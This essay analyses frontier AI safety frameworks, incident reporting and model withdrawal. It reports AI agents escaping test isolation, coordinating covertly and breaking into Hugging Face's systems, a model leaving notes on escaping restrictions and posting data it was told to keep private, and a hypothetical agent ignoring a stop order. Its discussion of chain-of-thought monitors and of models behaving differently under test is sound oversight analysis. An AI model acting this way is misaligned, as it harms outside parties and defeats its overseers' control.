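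Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm about its internal systems on 19 July, and its investigators connected it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which cites OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

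OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Agents first used a message board during training on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, OpenAI's security staff opened an incident, made repairs and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios concluded from OpenAI's technical report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

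The outside investigators could not say why the safeguards had failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The public relies mainly on OpenAI's account for all of these. OpenAI was frank about many failures in that account, but it chose what to include.

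In 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had escaped from testing and breached three companies, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

### How much harm an unreleased model can do

The incident proves that an unreleased model can harm outsiders, but not that it can cause a catastrophe. A data breach at one company is far less serious than what OpenAI defines as severe harm.

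The small scale of the damage is only mildly reassuring. The agents were looking for information about a test, and that seems to have limited the harm more than any barrier OpenAI had built. They had gained administrator access to parts of two companies' systems. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done much more damage.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes other ways an internal model could do harm. An employee could misuse a version that does not refuse requests, or an outsider could steal it. A model could copy itself to a server outside the company's control. It could also sabotage the research it helps with, for instance by altering a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result. There is little evidence of sabotage so far, but the opportunity is growing, and Transformer notes that Claude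 now writes more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. The article also mentions a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for its successors, on escaping the company's restrictions.

Failures in testing can prevent failures after release, but this justifies them only if the test is contained. Car makers, for example, crash cars on closed tracks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the July incident was more like a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and landing on people who were not even passengers.

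### Why internal models run with fewer safeguards

OpenAI's customers use its models behind several protections, including standing instructions to the model, filters for dangerous requests and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. OpenAI confirms that none of these was active in the July tests. It later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold.

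OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. They covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. In August, OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. By October, it estimated that the alert would have come more than 30 hours before the break-in and about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Both estimates may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour, and agents in the next incident may behave differently.

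Companies have a good reason to remove some safeguards during a test, because measuring a model's full capabilities requires a version that does not refuse. A safety framework meant to prevent harm can therefore lead a company to run its most capable model with the fewest restraints. But this reason applies only to safeguards that would lower the model's score. OpenAI could have monitored the agents and isolated them from the internet and still learned just as much about their hacking ability, since the tasks did not require attacking real companies.

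The gap between internal and external safeguards also appears when staff use a model for ordinary work. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model trained to work on long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, according to Transformer, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI then built new tests from these failures, improved its safeguards and restored staff access.

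This case complicates the critics' argument, because internal use revealed problems that formal testing had not. If a company barred its staff from using any model before release, it would lose that information, and customers might be the first to encounter the problems. Demanding better protection during internal use therefore makes more sense than demanding less internal use.

### Which existing rules would have applied

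The third premise is true by definition. It matters most for models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model in the July tests, because the deadline for anything required "before release" never arrives.

However, most of the frameworks METR compared contain some duties that begin earlier. The table lists the most relevant of these and shows whether each would cover a test like the one in July.

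| Rule | When it applies | Would it cover such a test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High: sufficient safeguards | Before deployment | No, because a test is not a deployment |
| OpenAI, High: security | During development | Partly, if OpenAI had rated the model High |
| OpenAI, Critical: sufficient safeguards | During development | Yes, but only if OpenAI had rated the model Critical or forecast that it would be |
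| Google DeepMind: review of a safety case | Before large-scale internal deployment of a model that could greatly speed up AI research | No, because the company was testing the model and not yet using it for work |
| Meta, Critical: continue only if the risk is acceptable | During development | Yes, but only if Meta had rated the model Critical |
| METR's template: safety case | Before internal deployment of a model that reaches the threshold for automated AI research | No, for the same reason as at Google DeepMind |

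A rule about internal deployment, such as Google DeepMind's, would therefore not have been enough.

OpenAI's Critical rule comes closest, since it requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". But OpenAI didn't designate any model as Critical until Astra in September. OpenAI also learns how dangerous a model is by testing it, while the strictest protections start only once it knows or predicts that the model is Critical, so the first serious test can take place under weaker protections. OpenAI could avoid this by leaning toward predicting that a model will be Critical, as it did with Astra in August.

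Capability thresholds also describe what a single model can do, but hundreds of agents carried out the July attack. OpenAI concluded that the agents became far more capable than any one of them by pooling their discoveries and computing power. A company that tests its agents one at a time could correctly place each below a threshold that the group would cross.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says that the company's risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development. This wording allows early assessment but does not require it. California law already requires quarterly reports to the state on the risks of internal use, but these reports are private.

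### A gap in the text or a failure to follow it

OpenAI did not clearly break its framework in July. It had not deployed the research model or rated any model as Critical. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was rated High, so OpenAI had a duty to secure it during development. Whether OpenAI failed in this duty depends on what "secure" means. Frameworks use the term mainly for protecting a model's weights from theft, whereas in July the models broke out. The agents' access to a research cluster suggests that OpenAI's defences were poor against both theft and breakouts, but OpenAI has not reported that anybody stole weights.

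OpenAI failed to enforce its own internal rules. It had barred the agents from the internet and from contact with each other, and it had an incident response plan. Some staff saw agents break these restrictions in late May, six weeks before the attack, but the information did not reach the people who could have stopped the tests. Staff could have passed it on without any change to the published framework. California has since sued OpenAI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

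It seems that poor practice caused the incident and that, because of a gap in OpenAI's framework, this practice broke no clear public promise. An outsider who compared OpenAI's conduct with the framework's text could have found the company fully compliant on the day its agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's later statements support this reading. In August it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it announced changes to the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the rulebook was outdated. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.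 OpenAI was still working on a framework that would require this, which suggests that the 2025 text did not cover training properly.

### OpenAI's three stages

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that are part of a scheme that divides a model's life into three stages instead of two. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The table follows the summary in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

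| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train, test and use it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment (training the model to behave as intended), filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it | Alignment, filters and investigation after the fact |

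OpenAI isolates its models during research because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and monitors everything they generate. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert the security team and the job stops automatically. Researchers must also link every job that runs agents to an approved safety case, as Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs*. A central system called Control Room can stop any such job within 35 seconds of an instruction, and the models also stop if Control Room breaks down.

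When OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model can reach the internet, staff Slack messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Some of these tests replay records of past work in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to see what the new model would do. Once staff have access, OpenAI applies the same filters against cyber and biological misuse as for the public. It watches especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

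The extra review closes the gap that the long-task model exposed, because OpenAI can no longer treat internal use as an informal step before release. The rules for research matter more for the Hugging Face case. They apply to frontier models from the start, whether or not a model has reached a threshold or OpenAI plans to release it. This departs from the conditional rule at the centre of most frameworks. It also removes the circularity in the Critical rule, because OpenAI no longer has to discover that a model is dangerous before isolating it.

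An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how well such controls work, though OpenAI did not yet have all of them in place. Isolation failed again, and an agent in a training run put questions to a chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Detection was much faster than in July, when 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alarm that led OpenAI to them.

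OpenAI was also slow to respond, taking two and a half hours to stop the job. In August it had told staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this alert belonged in that category, staff took about five times as long as allowed. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, would not have removed most of this delay, because the 35 seconds it takes to stop a job are counted from when someone decides to stop it. After the incident, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to internet access.

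The reviews between stages have a different weakness. They depend on tests of how a model behaves, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a model may act differently when it recognises a test. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests overstated the risk, but tests of another model could understate it. Serious failures can also go unnoticed until staff start using a model, as happened with the long-task model, so monitoring during internal deployment has to catch what the review misses.

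Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and the move to more secure systems delayed OpenAI's research. A company under pressure from competitors will be tempted to make exceptions, which is one reason to put the rules in a binding text and have outsiders check them. OpenAI has begun to admit assessors from four organisations. But it published the three stages as a description of its current practice and did not write them into the Preparedness Framework, so it could drop the internal review without amending the framework.

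## After release: monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

After release, a company can learn how people use its model, including uses its testers never thought of. But anyone who wants to misuse the model can also access it.

OpenAI and Meta set few deadlines for their duties after release, as does Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for an imaginary frontier developer, is more exact. METR based it mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and revised it in November 2025 to include SB 53. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can show that it meets the EU AI Act's rules for such models by following the Code or in some other way. METR does not believe that its sample would reduce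 risks to acceptable levels, so the sample is better evidence of how precise a framework can be than of how safe a company should be.

| Duty | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | METR's sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model again | When OpenAI has reason to think the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds | Before deploying a new version, if its added capabilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk | When a significant change materially increases dangerous abilities | After any material change, and every six months for the most capable models |
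| Revise the safety case or model report | "As appropriate", with a decision every six months | No time limit | "Promptly" | Sent out within five business days of a confirmed update |
| Repair safeguards | No time limit | No time limit | No time limit | No time limit |
| Report incidents | "Within the required deadlines" | No time limit | "As appropriate" | First report within 2 to 15 days |

Meta is much more specific about the period before release, for which it sets some numerical test scores. The Future of Life Institute compared older versions of several frameworks with the EU Code, item by item. Under "continuous monitoring", it listed only pre-release tests for OpenAI and Meta, but it listed monitoring of live use for xAI and a yearly review of safeguards for Anthropic. Meta has since added rules on incidents and on updating its reports.

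Some vagueness is reasonable here, because a company can schedule its own tests but cannot know when or how someone will attack. It can still decide in advance how quickly it will respond. METR's sample, for example, sets deadlines for incident reports, but not for repairing a broken safeguard. A repair deadline may matter more, since reporting an attack promptly does not by itself stop it.

### Watching for misuse

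Monitoring starts at release and should continue for as long as the company offers the model. OpenAI looks for incidents through automated monitoring, reports from staff and users, and notices from regulators and the press. Its incident response plan covers how staff should judge severity and which teams they should notify. Meta promises to watch for malicious hacking across its products and to check that its biological and chemical safeguards still work. Google DeepMind's possible measures include verifying users, acting against accounts and rewarding outsiders who find flaws. None of the three frameworks sets a deadline for reviewing alerts, though OpenAI did set its staff one for the most serious alerts about its own internal agents.

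METR's sample is more specific about where to look, calling for the developer to search known malware and software repositories for its model. It also calls for an anonymous way for users to report problems. METR warns that a company might not ban a user until they have done significant harm. A careful attacker can also split a dangerous task into harmless-looking requests and send them to several companies' models, so that no company sees the whole plan.

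Monitoring matters most when a company has no good test to run before release. OpenAI thinks this is the case for many risks from harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence public opinion, and relies mainly on monitoring to deal with them.

METR's sample also requires the developer to seek an independent assessment of each major risk after release, unless the model is at least about as safe as one the developer has already shown to be safe. The developer gives the assessors free access to the most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's reasoning. It also promises not to retaliate over their findings and, except in unusual cases, not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. If it can't find a qualified assessor for a full risk assessment, it must treat its own results as less certain and widen its safety margin, so it gains little by skipping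 the search. The three companies promise less. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts, and Google DeepMind and Meta involve them where appropriate.

### Testing again when a model becomes more capable

In the earlier hacking example, a user's new tool pushed a released model above the company's threshold. The company's framework determines whether it must test the model again.

Google DeepMind would not automatically have to repeat its full assessment if a user built a tool that made a released model more capable. It repeats the assessment only for a new version that is materially more capable, and only if the gain is large enough to undermine the case for accepting the risk. A user's tool does not create a new version. Google DeepMind tries to prepare for such tools by testing models with the kind of software it expects people to build. It also sets "alert thresholds" to warn it before a model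 reaches a Critical Capability Level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one of these alerts for hacking. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards, although the model had not reached the critical level.

Meta publishes a new report if it releases a model with new tools that materially increase the model's dangerous abilities. After smaller changes, it assumes the model's risk level is the same and keeps safeguards at least as strong. These rules concern Meta's own changes, but Meta also promises to update its report if circumstances, which could include a user's tool, materially alter its earlier assessment.

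OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers major changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI also promises a new assessment if it has reasonable grounds to think that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. The user's tool could give it such grounds. Without them, OpenAI may run lighter tests "from time to time". METR's sample covers this case most clearly, listing better tools and better elicitation as reasons to update a model report, whoever is responsible for them. If the developer itself plans a material change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the modified model.

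All of these rules depend on the company finding out about the tool. For this reason a fixed schedule is useful, and in its November revision METR requires a full assessment of the most capable models at least every six months. The developer can skip it if:

- the model and the ways people can use it have not changed,
- a more capable model will replace it within a month, or
- the model is about as safe as one that the developer has already shown to be safe, or safer.

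OpenAI allows itself nearly the same exceptions but promises less, since it only has to decide every six months whether an update is necessary. Even under METR's schedule, a model could go almost six months without another test if a dangerous tool appeared the day after an assessment and nobody noticed it.

### Updating the safety case and repairing safeguards

A safety case relies on facts that can change after release. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe because a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and monitoring later shows that it blocks only 90%. Ten times as many dangerous requests now get through, so the company can no longer use the original argument.

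When OpenAI accepts a risk, its rules require it to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would stop applying, so staff know in advance which monitoring results should reopen the decision. METR's sample requires the same information in the report that a developer sends to the authorities. OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing these conditions, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether one has been met.

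At Google DeepMind, monitoring results "may" lead to a new safety case, and any material update goes to "the appropriate governance function", which the company does not name. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, calls the new governance section thin and criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement. At Meta, by contrast, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the reports and answers to the Chief AI Officer.

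OpenAI's response teams contain an incident, look for the underlying cause and then work on a lasting fix. Google DeepMind lists finding and patching jailbreaks among its possible safeguards, and Meta promises to keep developing new safeguards.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the hackers. Anthropic says it banned their accounts as it identified them over the next ten days, and later improved its detection systems. The hackers had already broken into a few of their targets, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

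### Incident deadlines in California and the EU

SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the harm. The clock starts when the company learns that its model caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. METR's sample follows the Code here and gives these deadlines for the first report, except in exceptional circumstances:

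| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The companies' own frameworks add little to what the law requires. OpenAI promises to meet whatever deadlines the law sets, with one subsidiary responsible in the United States and another in the EU. Google DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model at a Critical Capability Level poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

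Suppose that Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, has grown enough for both sets of rules to apply. A power company uses Larkfield's model as an agent. Early on Monday 1 March 2027, the agent ignores an order to stop and destroys two large electrical transformers, and a technician suffers burns. The power company calls Larkfield at 9:00. Nobody knows yet whether the model or the power company's software caused the incident. At 14:00 on Wednesday, Larkfield's engineers find logs suggesting that the model did.

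In California, loss of control over a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident if it injures someone. Larkfield must report by 16 March if the 15 days run from Monday's call. It could argue that it discovered the incident only on Wednesday, when it learned of the model's role, which would move the deadline to 18 March, but the earlier date is safer. If the engineers also find on Wednesday that the agent still controls equipment near other workers, the 24-hour rule applies, and Larkfield must alert an authority by 14:00 on Thursday.

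In the EU, the destroyed transformers bring the two-day deadline into effect. Larkfield learned on Wednesday that its model was the likely cause, so its first report is due on Friday 5 March. The report covers:

1. when the incident started and ended,
2. the harm and who suffered it,
3. the chain of events,
4. the model involved,
5. the evidence that the model contributed,
6. what Larkfield has done or plans to do,
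7. what it recommends that the authorities do.

Larkfield can submit the full analysis of causes later. If the problem remains unresolved, it must send an update within four weeks, by 2 April. If it resolves the problem on 20 April, its final report is due by 19 June.

European officials would therefore hear about the incident 11 days before the California deadline, unless the 24-hour rule applied. If the technician had escaped injury, Larkfield might not have had to report to California, but the European deadline would have been the same. Both rules give a company more time if it is slow to discover what happened. The EU Code limits this by counting the time from "reasonably likely", so Larkfield can't wait for proof.

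### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

Withdrawing a model is more disruptive than not releasing it, because people already depend on it. Businesses have built products around it, and an older replacement may behave differently or fail at some tasks. Security teams may need it to defend against attacks. The company also loses existing revenue, so it will probably demand stronger evidence of danger to withdraw a model than to delay its release.

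None of the three companies specifies a finding that would force it to withdraw a released model. OpenAI explains when it won't deploy a model, and its response teams can act to contain an incident, but its governance framework does not specify when that action must include withdrawal. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to act if a model's risks become unacceptable, with possible measures including restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include model recalls, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

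A company can often restrict access to a dangerous ability without withdrawing the model. METR's sample suggests checking customers' identities and sending hacking requests from unverified customers to a weaker model. It also suggests starting with a small group of users and widening access as monitoring results come in, much as OpenAI planned to do for Astra's advanced hacking abilities. Early restrictions cause less disruption because few people rely on the model yet.

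Google DeepMind considers which other models are publicly available when it judges risk, and this could make withdrawal less likely over time. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind can conclude that its own model adds little risk. This makes sense for one company, since attackers could still use the competitor's model if it withdrew its own. But if every company reasons this way, each can cite the others' models as a reason to keep its own available, and none will withdraw.

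Companies can act quickly when withdrawal is easy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and three days later the company began to restore the previous version. That version still worked, and customers had not had much time to become dependent on the update. The problem was also much less serious than the catastrophic risks that frameworks cover, so the case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model that customers had used for a year.

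### Open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model. Anyone with a copy can run it privately, remove the filters and train it to stop refusing requests. The company can't see what these users do or cut off their access. It can still search for signs of the model in malware and public forums. It can also release a safer version or stop distributing the original, but attackers can keep using the copies they already have.

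Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards leads to one serious misuse a year on average. If the company hosts the model and fixes the flaw within a month, the expected number of misuses is 1/12. If it publishes the weights and people use the model for five years, the expected number is 5, or 60 times as many. To keep the expected harm the same, the open-weight developer would need safeguards that allow only one sixtieth as many misuses a year. The ratio could be lower if society's defences improve, or higher if people find better ways to use the model, but in both cases the developer has to deal with the risk before release.

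Before publishing a model's weights, Meta trains the model further in dangerous subjects to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It also assumes that attackers can retrain the model, so a high refusal rate is not enough. METR's sample is stricter and rules out open weights for any model that reaches its chemical and biological risk tier. Google DeepMind can accept less protection for a model's weights than it normally recommends if it decides the benefits of open release outweigh the risks, but it doesn't explain how it would compare them.

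A developer can also host a model for some months before publishing the weights. Meta's framework allows for this, and Meta updates its report when a model moves from closed to open release. During the hosting period, the company can collect evidence of actual misuse and can still withdraw the model. However, users of a hosted model usually can't remove its safeguards or retrain it freely, so even a year without incidents would be weak evidence of what attackers could do with the weights.

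## How far a company may depart from its framework or rewrite it

Companies chose and worded most of the duties described so far themselves. A company can loosen such a duty in three ways without breaking it:

- It can use its discretion within the text, by deciding what a word like "sufficient" means.
- It can invoke a rival clause, which permits weaker safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without comparable ones.
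- It can replace the text.

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company, has promised "sufficient" safeguards before it releases any model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Its new model could do so, and its filter stops only 70% of dangerous requests. Larkfield could declare that 70% is sufficient, or point to a competitor that has no filter. Its board could also delete the promise the day before the release. In each case, an outsider who compared Larkfield's conduct with its current framework would find that it had complied.

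Discretion is the most common of the three. OpenAI used it in deciding that its safeguards for Astra "sufficiently minimize" the risk. METR quotes even looser wording from other companies. Amazon will apply "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a threshold, and xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Some discretion is unavoidable, because nobody can foresee every case. Rival clauses and rewrites give a company more freedom, since it can use them even when the text is clear.

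### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (14 May 2025), Anthropic promised safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". It grouped them into AI Safety Levels. Safeguards at the third level, ASL-3, had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from most attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If it then lacked the required safeguards, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training on any model at least as capable.

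This pledge required Anthropic to stop training only if the necessary security was missing. Anthropic allowed itself to keep training while its safeguards against misuse were unfinished. It had also not yet defined ASL-4, though it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. For a model that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even state-backed users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such a model consists of ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and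 better red teaming. Anthropic hopes to see the recommendations adopted but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable | Carry out Anthropic's own plans and recommend a more ambitious standard to the industry |
| Doubt about a threshold | Act as though the model has crossed it | Discuss in a Risk Report whether the model has crossed it |
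| Missing safeguards | Use equivalent temporary measures, or else withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Regular reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports when Anthropic deploys a model | A Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and the riskiest internal ones |
| Future work | Plans for tests and safeguards | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals that are not binding |
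| Outside review | Expert advice and a yearly check of whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The same yearly check and a public review of some Risk Reports |

The new version has stronger reporting requirements. Anthropic must state how much risk remains in absolute terms, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it previously described. The reports also cover some internal models, and so include part of the period before release that most frameworks neglect.

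Anthropic must get external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much of the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewer then sees an almost complete text and publishes an assessment. Anthropic has also let METR review some of its reports when the policy did not require it.

### When Anthropic must now delay a model

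Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI research. Whether it must delay such a model depends on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
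| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and cannot make such an argument | None |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation applies | None fixed in advance, since it will use its "best judgment" |

The change in how Anthropic handles uncertainty may matter more than the change in the pledge itself. Uncertainty about a model led to stronger safeguards under version 2.2, whereas version 3.0 leaves Anthropic free to proceed when it is uncertain about competitors. A company rarely has clear evidence of what its competitors are about to build.

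Anthropic's duty to wait can also end before a model is safe. Suppose it needs six months to make a model safe but has only a four-month lead over its competitors. It must wait while it has the lead, but may then continue with two months of safety work unfinished.

Some dangerous models never trigger the duty to delay. A model that could help design a new pandemic pathogen but couldn't automate AI research would not count as highly capable. Anthropic would have to apply the protections in its own plan, which must be at least as strong as ASL-3, but would not have to delay.

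### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July. The July revision, version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), appears to be current.

In April, Anthropic softened the new approach slightly by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the policy does not require a delay. This statement of intent does not oblige it to pause. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) called the addition a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request an external review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

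In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It lowered the level of harm required from damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 to damage comparable or worse. But it raised the ability a model needs to meet the threshold, from giving skilled teams significant help to substituting for world-leading specialists.

The July version redefined automated AI research, the threshold that makes a model "highly capable". A model now meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. AI tools that only offset a slowdown don't meet the second condition, even if they double the rate of progress. Suppose computing and algorithms together used to improve ninefold a year. They still do with AI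 tools, but would now improve only threefold without them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold improvement make ninefold, but the overall rate is the same as before.

Anthropic says it changed the definition of the threshold because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found hard to define. That is a sensible reason, but the change also affects when the duty to delay and the compulsory external review begin, since both depend on that definition.

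### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the best-known rival clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
2. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
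4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition is weak if the rival's safeguards are poor. If a rival's filter stopped 20% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could lower its own rate from 95% to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

Before Anthropic rewrote its framework, version 2.2 had a similar clause in a footnote. If a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the total risk from AI and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause was looser than OpenAI's because it could apply before the rival passed the threshold and did not require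 Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

Version 3.0 made the exception the general rule. Anthropic has to delay only if it is clearly ahead or every close competitor is safe, so it no longer has to establish that a rival has behaved badly. For decisions that rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, version 3.0 added requirements that Anthropic publish a comparison with its competitors and that both the board and the trust approve the Risk Report. In other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can approve the report themselves. But Risk Reports don't accompany every release, and the policy does not specify whether this approval must come before the model is released.

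A company can also take rivals into account through the way it measures risk, without a special clause, as Google DeepMind does. Meta's 2025 thresholds, as METR quotes them, depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Once a competitor's model could enable the same attack, Meta's model no longer met that test, so its risk rating could fall without an announcement. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses 2023 as its reference year for weapons.

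### The argument for flexibility

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) argued that thresholds had proved ambiguous, that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had acted slowly. The policy adds that if one company paused, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

There is good evidence that the risk is hard to judge, at least in biology. According to Anthropic, its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. This ambiguity is a reason for better tests and fuller reports. It is a poor reason to weaken the consequences of crossing a threshold,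 because version 2.2 already had a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic reports that it followed the rule and put the safeguards in place, but it complains that its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade others to act.

The claim that the safeguards are impossible rests on a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level on its security scale, SL5, is "currently not possible". However, Anthropic recommends security only roughly at SL4, even for the most dangerous capabilities in version 3.0. A company can also keep a promise to pause when the safeguards are impossible, by not training the model. Impossibility makes the pause longer and more expensive, so the argument depends on whether such a pause would do any good.

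To test that, suppose that Larkfield's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a rival's has a 3% chance. If the two are independent, the total risk is

1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 3.97%.

If Larkfield pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 3%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it pushes the rival's risk above 3.97%, for example because the rival gains Larkfield's customers or because Larkfield's safety research stops. Anthropic gives no estimate of this effect and acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A pause could also reduce the rival's risk if the rival was hurrying to keep up with Larkfield.

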